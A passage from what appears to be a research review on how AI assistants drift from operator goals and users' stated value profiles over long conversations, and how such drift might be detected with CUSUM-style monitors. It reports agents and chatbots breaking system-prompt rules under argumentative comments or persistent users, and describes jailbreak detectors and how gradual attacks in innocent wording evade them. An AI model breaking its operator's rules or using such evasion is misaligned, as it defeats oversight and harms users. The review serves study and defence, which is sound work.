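where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *M* the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and *T* the total. An agent that inherits a portfolio made up entirely of the wrong stocks starts at 1 before it has done anything. In the test with a temporary goal, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, and this counted as drift. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) stresses the same distinction between the record of a mistake and its lasting effects in the world.

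In a second setting, a hospital emergency queue, the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably under continued pressure. Menon and colleagues think the models recovered mainly because the task is simpler. It may also help that patients keep leaving the queue, so less of the earlier agent's work has to be undone.

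### Arguments that build up in a codebase

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested whether it matters which of two conflicting values a rule favours. They gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in random order, with a system prompt rule that favoured one value in a pair. The pairs were usefulness of data and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. For example, one rule required the agent to anonymise all user records, while its opposite required it to leave them raw. The code included comments with arguments against the rule in force, except in a control condition. The researchers ran each version ten times on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

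GPT-5 mini broke rules that went against security or privacy far more readily than rules that protected them. Given a rule favouring efficiency and comments favouring security, it had no violations at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. It nearly always broke a rule requiring raw data when there were comments, but never without them. Haiku 4.5 also abandoned the raw-data rule under pressure and increasingly broke a rule requiring it to write passwords into the code, but it kept following the efficiency rule. Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way on privacy, exporting personal data despite a rule to anonymise it.

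The asymmetry looks like the effect of a model's baseline leaning, but it may also reflect the strength of the arguments. A warning that auditors have found a serious privacy breach is a better reason to break a rule than a complaint about slow software, and the operator might even want the agent to act on the warning.

The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain why violations grew. But by the ninth task, an agent had seen many more comments and usually several of its own violations. Either could have caused the increase, and the researchers did little to separate the causes. One result that does look like precedent came from Grok's ten runs with the efficiency rule and comments favoring security. One run broke the rule at every task, while the other nine never broke it. Grok seems to have kept the reading of the rule it adopted at the start of each run, though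 one run is weak evidence.

### From an operator's goal to a user's values

In all three goal-drift studies, an operator sets the goal, and the emails and comments have no authority to change it, so any departure from it is an error. But when an assistant follows a user's latest request over the user's profile, it may simply be obeying the user.

Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while both Gemini versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPT models, yet it was among the models most likely to adopt another agent's drift. How reliably a model follows the system prompt over the user is therefore a poor guide to whether it will resist the influence of its own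 history.

The earlier requests are also evidence of what the user wants. Someone who has made seven requests that favor work may care about work more than the profile suggests, and an assistant should take that into account. But the assistant's replies add very little to this evidence, because they show that the assistant agreed rather than what the user values. Precedent becomes a problem because a model may give weight to its own replies as well as to the requests.

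Some parts of the agent experiments have parallels in a user's conversations with an assistant. A temporary goal is like an exception with an end date, such as "work comes first until the report is done". The results on undoing suggest that once the report is done, the assistant might stop adding new work but leave the standing block on Saturday mornings in place. Changing the system prompt, as the researchers did in one test, is like a user noticing the slide and restoring the 9 in the middle of a conversation. An assistant that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off would carry on as before, so the user would do better to start a new conversation. The test in which GPT-4o-mini was replaced partway through is like a user returning to an old conversation after the developer has changed the model behind it.

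Other parts don't carry over. The fund manager chooses between two goals and almost always pursues one or the other, whereas the weekend goes from 9 to 1 gradually. The agents also worked through one continuous history. If the user makes each request in a new conversation, the assistant has no earlier replies to copy, and only saved memories or the calendar itself can preserve a precedent.

Earlier concessions do not bind an assistant. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price. Employees who cited deadlines, budgets or their own authority could persuade a compliant agent to break the rule, but they could also persuade an agent that had broken it to comply again. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. An assistant that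 has made seven concessions may still be able to cite the user's profile, and may return to it if the user asks.

### Separating precedent from length

Researchers could ask one copy of an assistant for working Sundays at once and lead another copy to the same request in eight steps. This would show whether the steps make warnings about the profile less common, but not whether precedent or the length of the conversation is responsible. To separate the two, researchers would need to keep the final request the same and vary what comes before it.

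| Conversation before the final request | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Unrelated questions and answers | The effect of length |
| The seven earlier requests, with replies that protect the weekend | The effect of what the user has been asking for |
| The seven earlier requests, with replies that concede | The effect of precedent |

The three conversations would need to be equally long. The replies that protect the weekend should do so without mentioning the profile, for example by offering the client a call on Monday. Mentioning it would remind the assistant of it, and the last comparison would then measure the loss of a reminder as well as the effect of precedent. Researchers could also vary the share of concessions from none to all seven, as Sinha and colleagues did with errors. A steady fall in warnings as concessions increase would be much stronger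 evidence than a single difference between conversations.

The test should control for the calendar as well as the transcript. Seven concessions would normally leave the calendar full of work, and an assistant might plan another working Sunday because the clients now expect one, rather than because of its earlier replies. Each conversation should therefore run once with a calendar full of work and once with the family's plans intact. If the assistant fails to mention the profile only when the calendar is full, deleting its old replies won't help the user, and the work booked on Saturdays will have to be removed.

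## Users who test or keep pushing against a boundary

In the example so far, the user with the weekend requests has wanted what they asked for. The same messages could also come from someone who is testing the assistant and hopes it will object. Other people push against a limit because they are curious, enjoy pushing, think the limit is a mistake, or want what it rules out.

### Why people push

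Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 adults in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether people had ever tried to get something from the chatbot that it had refused to provide. About 14% had done so to explore its capabilities and boundaries, 13% for entertainment and 13% to get specific information. The researchers added the first reason after volunteers who tried out the questionnaire suggested it.

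Of the 231 respondents who had tried, 103 gave several reasons, so the motives are hard to separate even when people report their own. Someone can enjoy the game, learn where the limit lies and also want the answer. Two respondents added other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

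Of the 338 people who had met a refusal and said how they responded, 68% had tried to get past it at least once, so pushing seems to be a normal reaction to a refusal. Most of the 906 respondents had never tried, but many of them had never met a refusal. The answers date from mid-2024, and companies have since replaced the chatbots they describe. The answers also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

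In a smaller study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for about a month with Day, a companion chatbot that the researchers had built and told to present itself as a human. Eleven participants tested what Day could do. One told it "I love you" to see whether it had human traits. Another invented a scenario in which Spider-Man was a Confederate president, then went back to ordinary conversation to see whether Day would question it. A third, who doubted that Day could remember earlier conversations, tested its memory. All three only wanted to see how Day would reply.

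Users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, push for other reasons as well. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,374 posts from the service's Reddit forum. One user had tried to make a character commit a violent act and reported that the service wouldn't generate a response. Another wanted more limits, to write a story suitable for children, and asked what to put in the character's description to keep it from "going off the rails". The researchers placed both posts under one theme, the wish to manage the boundaries of a conversation. A language model identified this theme in 10.5% of the posts, but it also covers complaints about privacy, so the figure doesn't show how many users test limits.

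People who set a limit for themselves have another reason to push against it, because they intend to rely on it later. Someone who writes "never plan work on a Sunday, even if I ask you to" probably expects to be tired or under pressure when the rule matters, and might sensibly test it before then. Making the request is a better check than asking the assistant what it would do, because Geng and colleagues found that models' stated views and their actions often change separately. The researchers in these three studies didn't ask people why they push against their own limits, so the studies can't show how common this reason is.

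### Limits set by the company and limits set by the user

The two Character.AI users faced different kinds of limit. The company had ruled out the violent scene, and no user could lift that rule. The limit on the children's story was the user's own, and they could have dropped it at any time.

When a company sets a limit, an assistant doesn't need to know whether a request is a test. If the rule forbids instructions for making a drug, the assistant should refuse both someone who is curious about the rule and someone who wants the drug. When a user sets their own limit, the right reply depends on why they are asking. A user who is testing the assistant hopes it will keep to the limit, while one who has changed their mind wants it to comply and is entitled to that.

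The limits people want for themselves are also less rigid than a company's. In Yun and colleagues' study, 12 of the 22 participants wanted to set their own constraints on Day. They said this after seeing the hidden goals and personal profiles that Day had worked from, which may have prompted the wish. Some wanted to be able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired", or not to change the topic until they were ready. Both limits depend on how the user feels, and the user decides when they end. If a user sets the first limit and later asks Day a searching question about themselves, they may no longer be tired, or they may be too tired to remember why they set it.

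Users can also delete their own limits from the conversation. One Character.AI user in Ma and colleagues' data recommended telling the chatbot to stop doing something, then deleting that message so that the story still reads well. The limit may work for a while, but if the user later asks for what they had ruled out, the chatbot has no record of the limit to compare the request with.

Most research on persistent users concerns limits the user didn't choose. In the four studies below, the researchers decided what the chatbot should not do and counted it as a failure whenever the chatbot did it. The results show how well a limit holds up in a long or insistent conversation, but we can't infer from them how often giving way would be wrong if the user had set the limit and could lift it.

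### What persistence does

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, compared two ways a user might keep pushing a chatbot. They had GPT-5.2 invent 50 patients, each with a mental health problem, a life history and a plan for gradually asking more of a chatbot. GPT-5.2 played these patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three models. In the scripted version, the patient followed the plan whatever the chatbot replied. In the adaptive version, GPT-5.2 looked for weaknesses in each reply and wrote the next message to exploit them. The conversation ended when the chatbot crossed a line, for example by promising that nothing could go wrong, acting as a therapist or presenting itself as the patient's main support.

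| Model | Breaches, scripted | Average turn of breach | Breaches, adaptive | Average turn of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 88% | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 88% | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 88% | 4.64 |

Adapting to the replies barely changed how many conversations ended in a breach, but it halved the time to reach one. About half of the breaches in each version were guarantees such as "You will definitely be fine". Others went further. In the adaptive version, one patient, a newly sober man who distrusted the health system, wanted a private sponsor, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to hold him to account in a way that was "nightly, strict, and confidential".

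The study had no comparison group of patients who talked about the same problems without asking for more, so some of these breaches might have happened anyway. A chatbot with a 10% chance of a breach at every turn would also reach 87% by turn 20, but its breaches would come at about turn 7 on average. The scripted breaches came later, which suggests that the growing demands had some effect, but the adaptive ones came earlier.

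*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios that clinicians had written, and talked to 18 chatbots. Whenever a chatbot refused a request or set a safety limit, the researchers could copy the conversation and continue it in three ways: the teenager accepted the limit, asked again in a different way, or used emotional pressure to keep asking. The researchers ran the conversations with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first. They produced 32,555 conversations in all.

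The table shows how many percentage points more often the chatbots failed after the teenager pushed back.

| What the chatbot should not do | No added prompt | Prompt about teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Give a mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Give advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Give a medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

These increases are much smaller than the breach rates in Cheng and colleagues' study because they measure only what the pushing added. The prompt removed two thirds of the increase for substance misuse but little of the increase for mental health diagnoses. A general instruction to be careful may therefore protect some limits less than others.

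A teenager who accepts a limit also tends to stop asking, which gives the chatbot fewer chances to fail. The increases therefore reflect both emotional pressure and extra tries. Either way, the teenager who kept asking was more likely to get what the chatbot had first refused.

Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots produced before they replied. In 6% of cases, the chatbot noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a step that the researchers' criteria required, such as suggesting help from an adult. It almost always did so because the teenager had already said no. The automated judge marked 68% of those replies as failures. Accepting a refusal is a mistake when a child may be in danger, but it is often correct when an adult is deciding about their own calendar. A chatbot that learns to keep pressing children at risk could become tiresome to adults who have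 already made such a decision.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to a user who grows attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four different adults in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In the most demanding condition, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it and let it make decisions. Three other conditions each used only one of these kinds of escalation, and the control condition used none. The study ran every combination of user, model and condition five times, for a total of 800 conversations. A judge model scored each reply on seven signals, from 0 if the chatbot kept a boundary to 3 if it actively encouraged the attachment.

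The combined escalation raised the average score significantly in six of the eight models, by between 0.24 and 0.85 points, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.2 judged the same conversations, only four models showed a significant rise. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a 0 to about half of all replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 9%. GPT-5.2's scores for the control conversations were therefore already high and had less room to rise. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the user, and it comes from the same company as the two models that resisted best. However, the ranking of the models was nearly identical under both judges, so it is more reliable than the effect sizes.

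The models also responded differently as the conversation went on, so a user who keeps pushing may weaken some assistants' boundaries but not others'. Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it was a person rose by about a third of a point per turn. GPT-5 scored higher than in the control condition, but its score hardly changed from turn to turn, so the subject of the conversation may have mattered more than the escalation. The two Claude models' scores for attachment and dependence fell slightly, so they became a little firmer.

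The simulated users in all three studies pushed because they were instructed to. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied real conversations instead. They searched WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply followed their design code and a later one broke it. The code forbids chatbots to flatter users, pose as human or prolong a conversation needlessly, among other things. The researchers then had 16 models reply to the users' messages, with ChatGPT's earlier replies left in place. Grok 4.7 broke at least one of the relevant rules in 39% of the conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 47% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in 95%.

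The researchers had selected conversations that went wrong, so those percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. The users also weren't necessarily pushing for anything, since the most common fault in ChatGPT's original replies was an attempt to keep the conversation going, which few people ask for. The study shows that later replies can have faults even when the first has none, but it doesn't show that users' persistence causes them.

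Another experiment in *EUDAIMONIA* suggests that models can break rules even when the user isn't pushing them to. A simulated user who knew nothing about the rules continued 90 of the benchmark's conversations with three older models. When the first reply followed a rule, the model broke that rule within the next three exchanges 46% of the time. The opening messages tend to provoke such faults, so the rate would be lower in everyday use. Even so, the patients' persistence may not explain all of the breaches in Cheng and colleagues' study.

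### One message, two possible motives

Suppose the profile in the weekend example also contains the rule "Keep Sundays free of work, even if I ask for it." The user's eighth request is to plan every Sunday as a working day. The assistant points out the rule and asks whether the user still wants Sundays booked for work. The user writes, "Yes, I need the time. Please book them."

If this is a test, the user has noticed how much work has crept into their weekends and wants to know whether anything will stop it. A busy season starts next month, and they expect to be tired by then and to say "I need the time." They want to see whether one push will lift the rule, and they hope it won't.

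If the request is sincere, the user has taken on a new client, and the family has agreed to move its day together to Wednesday. The user had forgotten the rule until the assistant mentioned it. They have now answered a direct question and expect the assistant to act on the answer.

The seven earlier requests make the sincere explanation more likely, since few people spend weeks preparing a test. But the user could still be testing the assistant, which sees the same text either way and so has to give a sincere user and a tester the same reply.

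| Reply | What a tester learns | What a sincere user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Books every Sunday | One yes is enough to lift the rule | The assistant acts on a clear answer |
| Refuses because of the rule | The rule holds against one push | The assistant won't let them change their own plans |
| Books the coming Sunday and asks again about the rest | The rule slows work down but doesn't keep it out | Urgent work can go ahead, but a lasting change takes another message |
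| Books nothing yet and explains how to delete the rule | The rule holds until they deliberately remove it | They can have the Sundays after a minute in the settings |

Booking the Sundays for a tester does little harm if the assistant only adds calendar entries, because the user can delete them. It does more harm if the assistant has also told clients to expect replies or turned down invitations. But the tester does learn that an assistant that applies OpenAI's rules on later instructions literally will book the Sundays. This is useful because a user who learns it before the busy season can still make other arrangements, such as asking their partner to look after the family calendar.

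If the assistant refuses a sincere user, they can lose the client, or at least have to spend time entering the Sundays by hand. The refusal may also do lasting damage to the profile. An annoyed user might delete all of it, including the 9 for rest and family, which may still reflect their priorities. Or they might learn to claim that everything is urgent, which would make their later requests harder to interpret.

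Users adjust to what a chatbot does. In Yun and colleagues' study, 12 participants changed their behaviour in response to that of the chatbot, Day, and one stopped provoking it because that "felt like it was being mean to someone". These observations aren't about limits people had set for themselves, so the table's account of learning is an inference.

A test is informative only if the assistant would reply in the same way to a sincere request. If the assistant worked out which messages were tests and refused only those, testing would be useless. Suppose the assistant recognises the March message as a test and refuses. The user concludes that the rule works. In April they send a similar message with a real client's name and a real deadline. The assistant recognises that this one is sincere and books every Sunday. The user would have been better off if the assistant had failed the test, because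 they would have known not to rely on the rule.

The assistant should also answer honestly when a user tests it. One participant in the Day study asked how an AI could eat pizza, and Day answered that it wasn't an AI. If a user asks whether the Sunday rule will hold next month, the assistant can explain what it would normally do and admit that it may not do so every time, but it shouldn't promise that the rule will hold.

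When a rule includes the words "even if I ask for it", the last reply in the table does the least harm if the assistant misjudges the user's motive. A tester sees the rule hold, and a sincere user loses a minute. The reply is harder on someone who is driving or can't find the settings page, and an assistant that demanded this for every preference would soon be unbearable. The plain 9 for rest and family has no such wording. If the user had written only that, a clear yes to the assistant's question should be enough, and a tester who expected more resistance would need to write a stricter rule.

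A user who wants to test a rule can also limit any harm by choosing a Sunday on which the family has no plans. Disconnecting the calendar first would be even safer, but the test would then cover only the assistant's replies, not its actions. Passing one test doesn't prove that the assistant will always follow the rule, since an assistant that gives way 5% of the time will usually pass.

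## How accumulated departure can be measured

Because the assistant's values can shift over weeks, testing a single request isn't enough, and its behaviour has to be monitored as requests come in. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for language models in general, arguing that operators should check whether a system's behaviour has changed as well as whether an answer is good. They would score every interaction, establish how the score normally behaves, and apply a rule that raises an alarm when it departs from normal for long enough. A person can then review what happened.

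The total check, which compares the current arrangement with the profile, is a simple rule of this kind. But it relies on a single reading, which may be wrong, and it lets a small departure pass however long it lasts.

### A running total with an allowance

In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a method that takes duration into account. Factories use it to find machines that have gone slightly wrong, even if no single item is bad enough to reject. Statisticians call it the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Applied to a value profile, it works like this:

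1. Score how far each request departs from the profile, from 0 for no conflict to 1 for the largest possible conflict.
2. Subtract a fixed *allowance*, so that trivial departures don't count.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

If *d*ₜ is the score of request *t*, *k* the allowance and *h* the threshold, the total is

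*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*), with *S*₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*. The table shows the running total for three users, with an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Request | Every request departs by 0.2 | One exception of 0.4, then ordinary requests | One openly declared change of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 (alarm) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
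| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| 5 | 0.5 (alarm) | 0 | |

The first user sets off the alarm at the fifth request, although no single request scores close to 0.5. The effect of the second user's exception falls to zero after three ordinary requests. The third user's request sets off the alarm immediately, as would any request that scores 0.6 or more.

If every request departs from the profile by the same amount *d*, greater than the allowance *k*, the alarm comes after *h*/(*d* − *k*) requests, rounded up. It comes after three requests when *d* is 0.3 and after ten when *d* is 0.15. A user can depart from the profile by up to the allowance, 0.1, on every request without ever triggering the alarm.

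The floor at zero keeps earlier ordinary requests from offsetting later departures. Without it, 200 ordinary requests would bring the total to −20. If each request after that departed by 0.2, the total would take another 200 requests to return to zero.

An alarm shows that departures have added up, but not why. Pressure and a genuine change produce the same total, and the third user, who declared the change openly, sets off the alarm fastest. An alarm therefore gives the assistant reason to ask the user a question, but is a poor reason to refuse the request.

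### What to score

The result depends heavily on the baseline used for scoring. In the weekend example, each request lowers the priority of rest and family by one point out of ten, or 0.1. If the software compares each new arrangement with the previous one, every score is 0.1, the allowance cancels it, and the total is still zero when the user gives up every Sunday. If it compares each new arrangement with the profile, the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the totals after each request are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The alarm then comes at the fourth request, when the user sets aside a Saturday morning for the report.

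Unrelated requests can also prevent the alarm from going off. If a user makes an exception of 0.4 and then asks for three recipes before each further exception, the total returns to zero each time and the alarm never goes off. With only two recipes in between, it goes off at the third exception. A request for a recipe is no evidence that the user is resting at weekends, so the software should count only requests that relate to the value in question.

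Alternatively, it could score each week instead of each request. That would also handle standing arrangements better, because a single request for "every Saturday morning" takes a morning from the family every week.

The scores will also contain errors. Quality engineers often set the allowance at half the shift they want to catch, so a departure of 0.2 leads to an allowance of 0.1. They judge a threshold by the average number of observations before a false alarm. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five give an average of 465 observations.

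The threshold in the table above may produce frequent false alarms if the scores are noisy. Suppose a user keeps to the profile perfectly, but the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. By a standard approximation, a false alarm would occur about once every 70 requests. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would occur less than once every 100,000 requests. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy. The probe that Liscio and colleagues trained, which is close to what a profile would need, is only moderately accurate.

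The approximation also assumes that errors are independent. A scorer that mistakes a weekly dinner with friends for a client meeting would repeat the error every week, so the total would rise even though nothing had changed.

### Detectors built for harmful conversations

Most tests of detectors for gradual change concern jailbreaks. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect them. Before the model answers, a small network estimates from the model's internal activations how likely the conversation is to end in a harmful reply. The program converts this estimate into log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the difference to a running total. When the total comes close to the threshold, the program also simulates how the conversation might continue, eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the two groups of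 simulations end far apart, it raises the alarm before the total reaches the threshold.

CUSUM's running total makes the program wait for evidence to add up, which reduces false alarms but delays detection and misses more attacks. Without CUSUM, false alarms on the main benchmark rose from 7.9% to 13.8% of harmless conversations, but the program caught 93.8% of attacks instead of 88.7% and caught them earlier.

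Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, describes a cheaper detector that uses no model at all. It searches each message for suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to switch to an unrestricted mode, and calculates

score = highest score of any message + 0.45 × share of messages that match

plus bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition. It blocks the conversation at 0.7. Corll designed the formula to replace an average. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two messages and after twenty, so persistence alone can never take it to 0.7. The new formula gives 0.95.

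Averages can still work if the threshold is lower than the one for a single message. Psychologists successfully use them to monitor patients, with much narrower limits than single observations would need. Corll's formula uses the share of messages that match, so it doesn't accumulate as CUSUM does. Apart from the bonuses, two matches out of two score the same as twenty out of twenty.

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) combine three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information the replies have revealed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. They tried a weighted sum of the three and a small neural network that also used other features, such as the length of each reply.

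| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, three benchmarks | 88.7% to 91.8% | 6.6% to 8.0% | 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gives way |
| Corll, attacks assembled from suspicious sentences | 90.8% | 1.2% | not reported |
| Corll, gradual attacks in innocent wording | 0% | not reported | none caught |
| Mishra and colleagues, network, original wording | about 90%, by design | 0.8% | 1.83 turns before the end of an eight-turn conversation |
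| Mishra and colleagues, network, reworded conversations | about 90%, by design | 42.5% | not reported |

The third row is the most relevant to a value profile. Corll built nearly all the attacks in the second row from the same kinds of sentences that the patterns look for. As Corll had expected, the detector caught none of the attacks that escalated gradually in innocent language. The eight weekend requests contain no suspicious phrases either.

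The timing in the first row depends on when the model counts as having given way. Yan and colleagues require at least two of three classifiers to label its reply harmful. If one is enough, the alarm comes 1.53 turns too late on average. A gradual departure from a profile has no obvious point of no return, so a claim that an alarm came early would depend even more on the chosen threshold. The results also come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and several generations old.

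Mishra and colleagues found that a detector can easily appear to work when it doesn't. In one public collection, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one. The weighted sum separated the two groups almost perfectly, but so did counting the messages. When the researchers compared the attacks with harmless conversations that also had three messages, the sum ranked the harmless conversation as riskier in about 92% of pairs. The sum responded to changes of subject, which are more common in harmless conversations. An assistant that measured distance from the first message would make a similar mistake, flagging a user who moves from recipes to tax returns and overlooking eight requests about the same calendar.

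To remove the effect of conversation length, the researchers built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user messages and every attack has a harmless counterpart. The weighted sum wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations. The network wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but this rose to 42.5% when the researchers reworded the templates behind the conversations and repeated the whole procedure. A version of the network trained to ignore the type of attack wrongly flagged 17.5% of the reworded harmless conversations.

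Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. One set on the public collection flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a separate sample. With a threshold from the artificial benchmark, the network caught only 20.7% of human-written attacks.

GPT-4o-mini read each complete transcript and separated attacks from harmless conversations perfectly on both versions of the benchmark, although it had also written the rewordings. This suggests that, instead of adding up scores, the software could give a model the profile and the full list of relevant requests and ask how far the requests have moved from the profile. That takes more computing and still requires a record that spans weeks of separate conversations.

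Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In Corll's test, 5.5% of the conversations were attacks, and 81.5% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of conversations were attacks, 43% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At that same 1%, a detector with the detection and false-alarm rates from Yan and colleagues' main benchmark would be correct in only about one alarm in ten.

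### A decline with no normal period before it

All these detectors require a baseline of normal behavior, but some conversations have no normal period to supply one. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns, with one question at each turn. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth, even in conversations where the questions never became harder.

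Şenol then applied five standard detectors, including CUSUM, to conversations with planned changes in difficulty. The plan was to set each detector's threshold so that it raised an alarm in at most 5% of the conversations with constant difficulty. But performance had collapsed in those conversations too, so for accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the limit. With other measures, the detectors found at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns. The decline had started at the first turn, before a detector could establish a baseline.

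A separate replay of shorter tasks did include a normal period. Şenol put finished sessions in sequence, starting with sessions that left out the model's earlier replies and switching partway to sessions that included them. Including the replies lowers accuracy. The best detector caught 6.7% of the switches, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the thresholds allowed. The detectors were probably measuring the wrong things. In two of the three models, repeated answers became more alike after the switch, and in one the reasoning also became more coherent, so a detector based on falling quality would have missed the change. It would also miss drift away from a value profile if the replies stayed fluent.

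Şenol also calculated how little a single conversation can reveal. Suppose a detector averages the results of *W* turns across *m* conversations. It can reliably notice a drop in accuracy only if the drop is at least

δ = (*z*₁₋α σ₀ + *z*_β σ₁) / √(*mW*)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the spread of the results before and after the drop, and the two *z* values depend on the false-alarm rate α and the detection rate β that one wants. With 20 turns, an accuracy of 80% before the drop, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest noticeable drop is 24 percentage points. Checking at every turn raises it to 38. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points, while pooling 18 conversations brought this down to 10.

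A developer could pool conversations from many users to find out whether a new model follows profiles less well than the old one. But pooling can't reveal that the assistant is gradually departing from one user's profile, because other users have different profiles and different circumstances from week to week.

### One person as their own reference

Psychologists face a similar problem when they watch one patient for signs of relapse. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, describe the usual approach. In the first phase, researchers record the person's ordinary variation, and in the second they compare new observations with it. They track a running average,

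*z*ᵢ = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*z*ᵢ₋₁

where *x*ᵢ is the new observation and λ its weight, often 0.1 or less. An alarm comes when the average leaves the person's own limits. If a change is gradual, the method usually can't detect its beginning, because the new state is still so similar to the old one.

The first phase must not contain what one wants to detect. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* assigned each patient a 28-day baseline only when clinicians' ratings showed no current episode. Patients who joined the study during an episode had to wait until it ended before their baseline could begin.

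A user's profile partly solves this problem because it exists before the first request, so a later slide can't contaminate it. But it doesn't show how much the user ordinarily departs from it. Someone who writes "rest and family before work" may or may not consider one Saturday email a month normal, and the allowance depends on whether they do.

If the software learns the allowance from the user's behaviour, it runs into Şenol's problem. Suppose it treats the average departure over the first four weekend requests as normal. Those requests already include the start of the slide, so the allowance becomes 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the alarm comes at the sixth request instead of the fourth. By then the user has declined the family lunch. As an equivalent of the clinicians' ratings, the software could show the user the first month's requests and ask which were ordinary.

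A month may also provide too little data. Smit and colleagues report good results from five observations a day for 28 days, or 140 in total. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* used the same number but notes that there is little evidence on how many observations are best. A user who makes one relevant request a week would take more than two and a half years to make 140.

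Ordinary variation also depends on circumstances. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* notes that the standard method uses one average for the whole baseline, whatever the person was doing, and proposes versions that account for context. An accountant whose baseline comes from August would trigger a warning every March by working Saturdays, even though they may have had that work in mind when they wrote the profile.

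### What counts as a false alarm

In jailbreak research, an alarm is correct if the conversation was an attack. A departure from a profile can be real and still be what the user wants, so two kinds of unnecessary alarm should be counted separately. In the first, the score was wrong and the user had not departed from the profile. In the second, the score was right, but the user already knew about the departure and was content with it. The openly declared change of 0.9 is an example of the second kind. A more accurate scorer would reduce only the first kind.

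The jailbreak benchmarks contain nothing like the second kind, and outside judges would struggle to add it, because only the user knows whether a departure was welcome. A trial with real profiles would have to ask users after each alarm whether their requests had moved away from the profile and whether they had already noticed. An alarm is useful if the requests had moved away and the user had not noticed.

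Such a trial would also need many quiet periods, meaning periods without a real departure. If a detector raises no alarm in *n* quiet periods, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Şenol gives values of 78% for two periods and 22% for twelve. So a user who has had no alarm in twelve quiet weeks can't be sure that the weekly false-alarm rate is below one in five. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 quiet weeks without an alarm, which is possible across many users but not for one.

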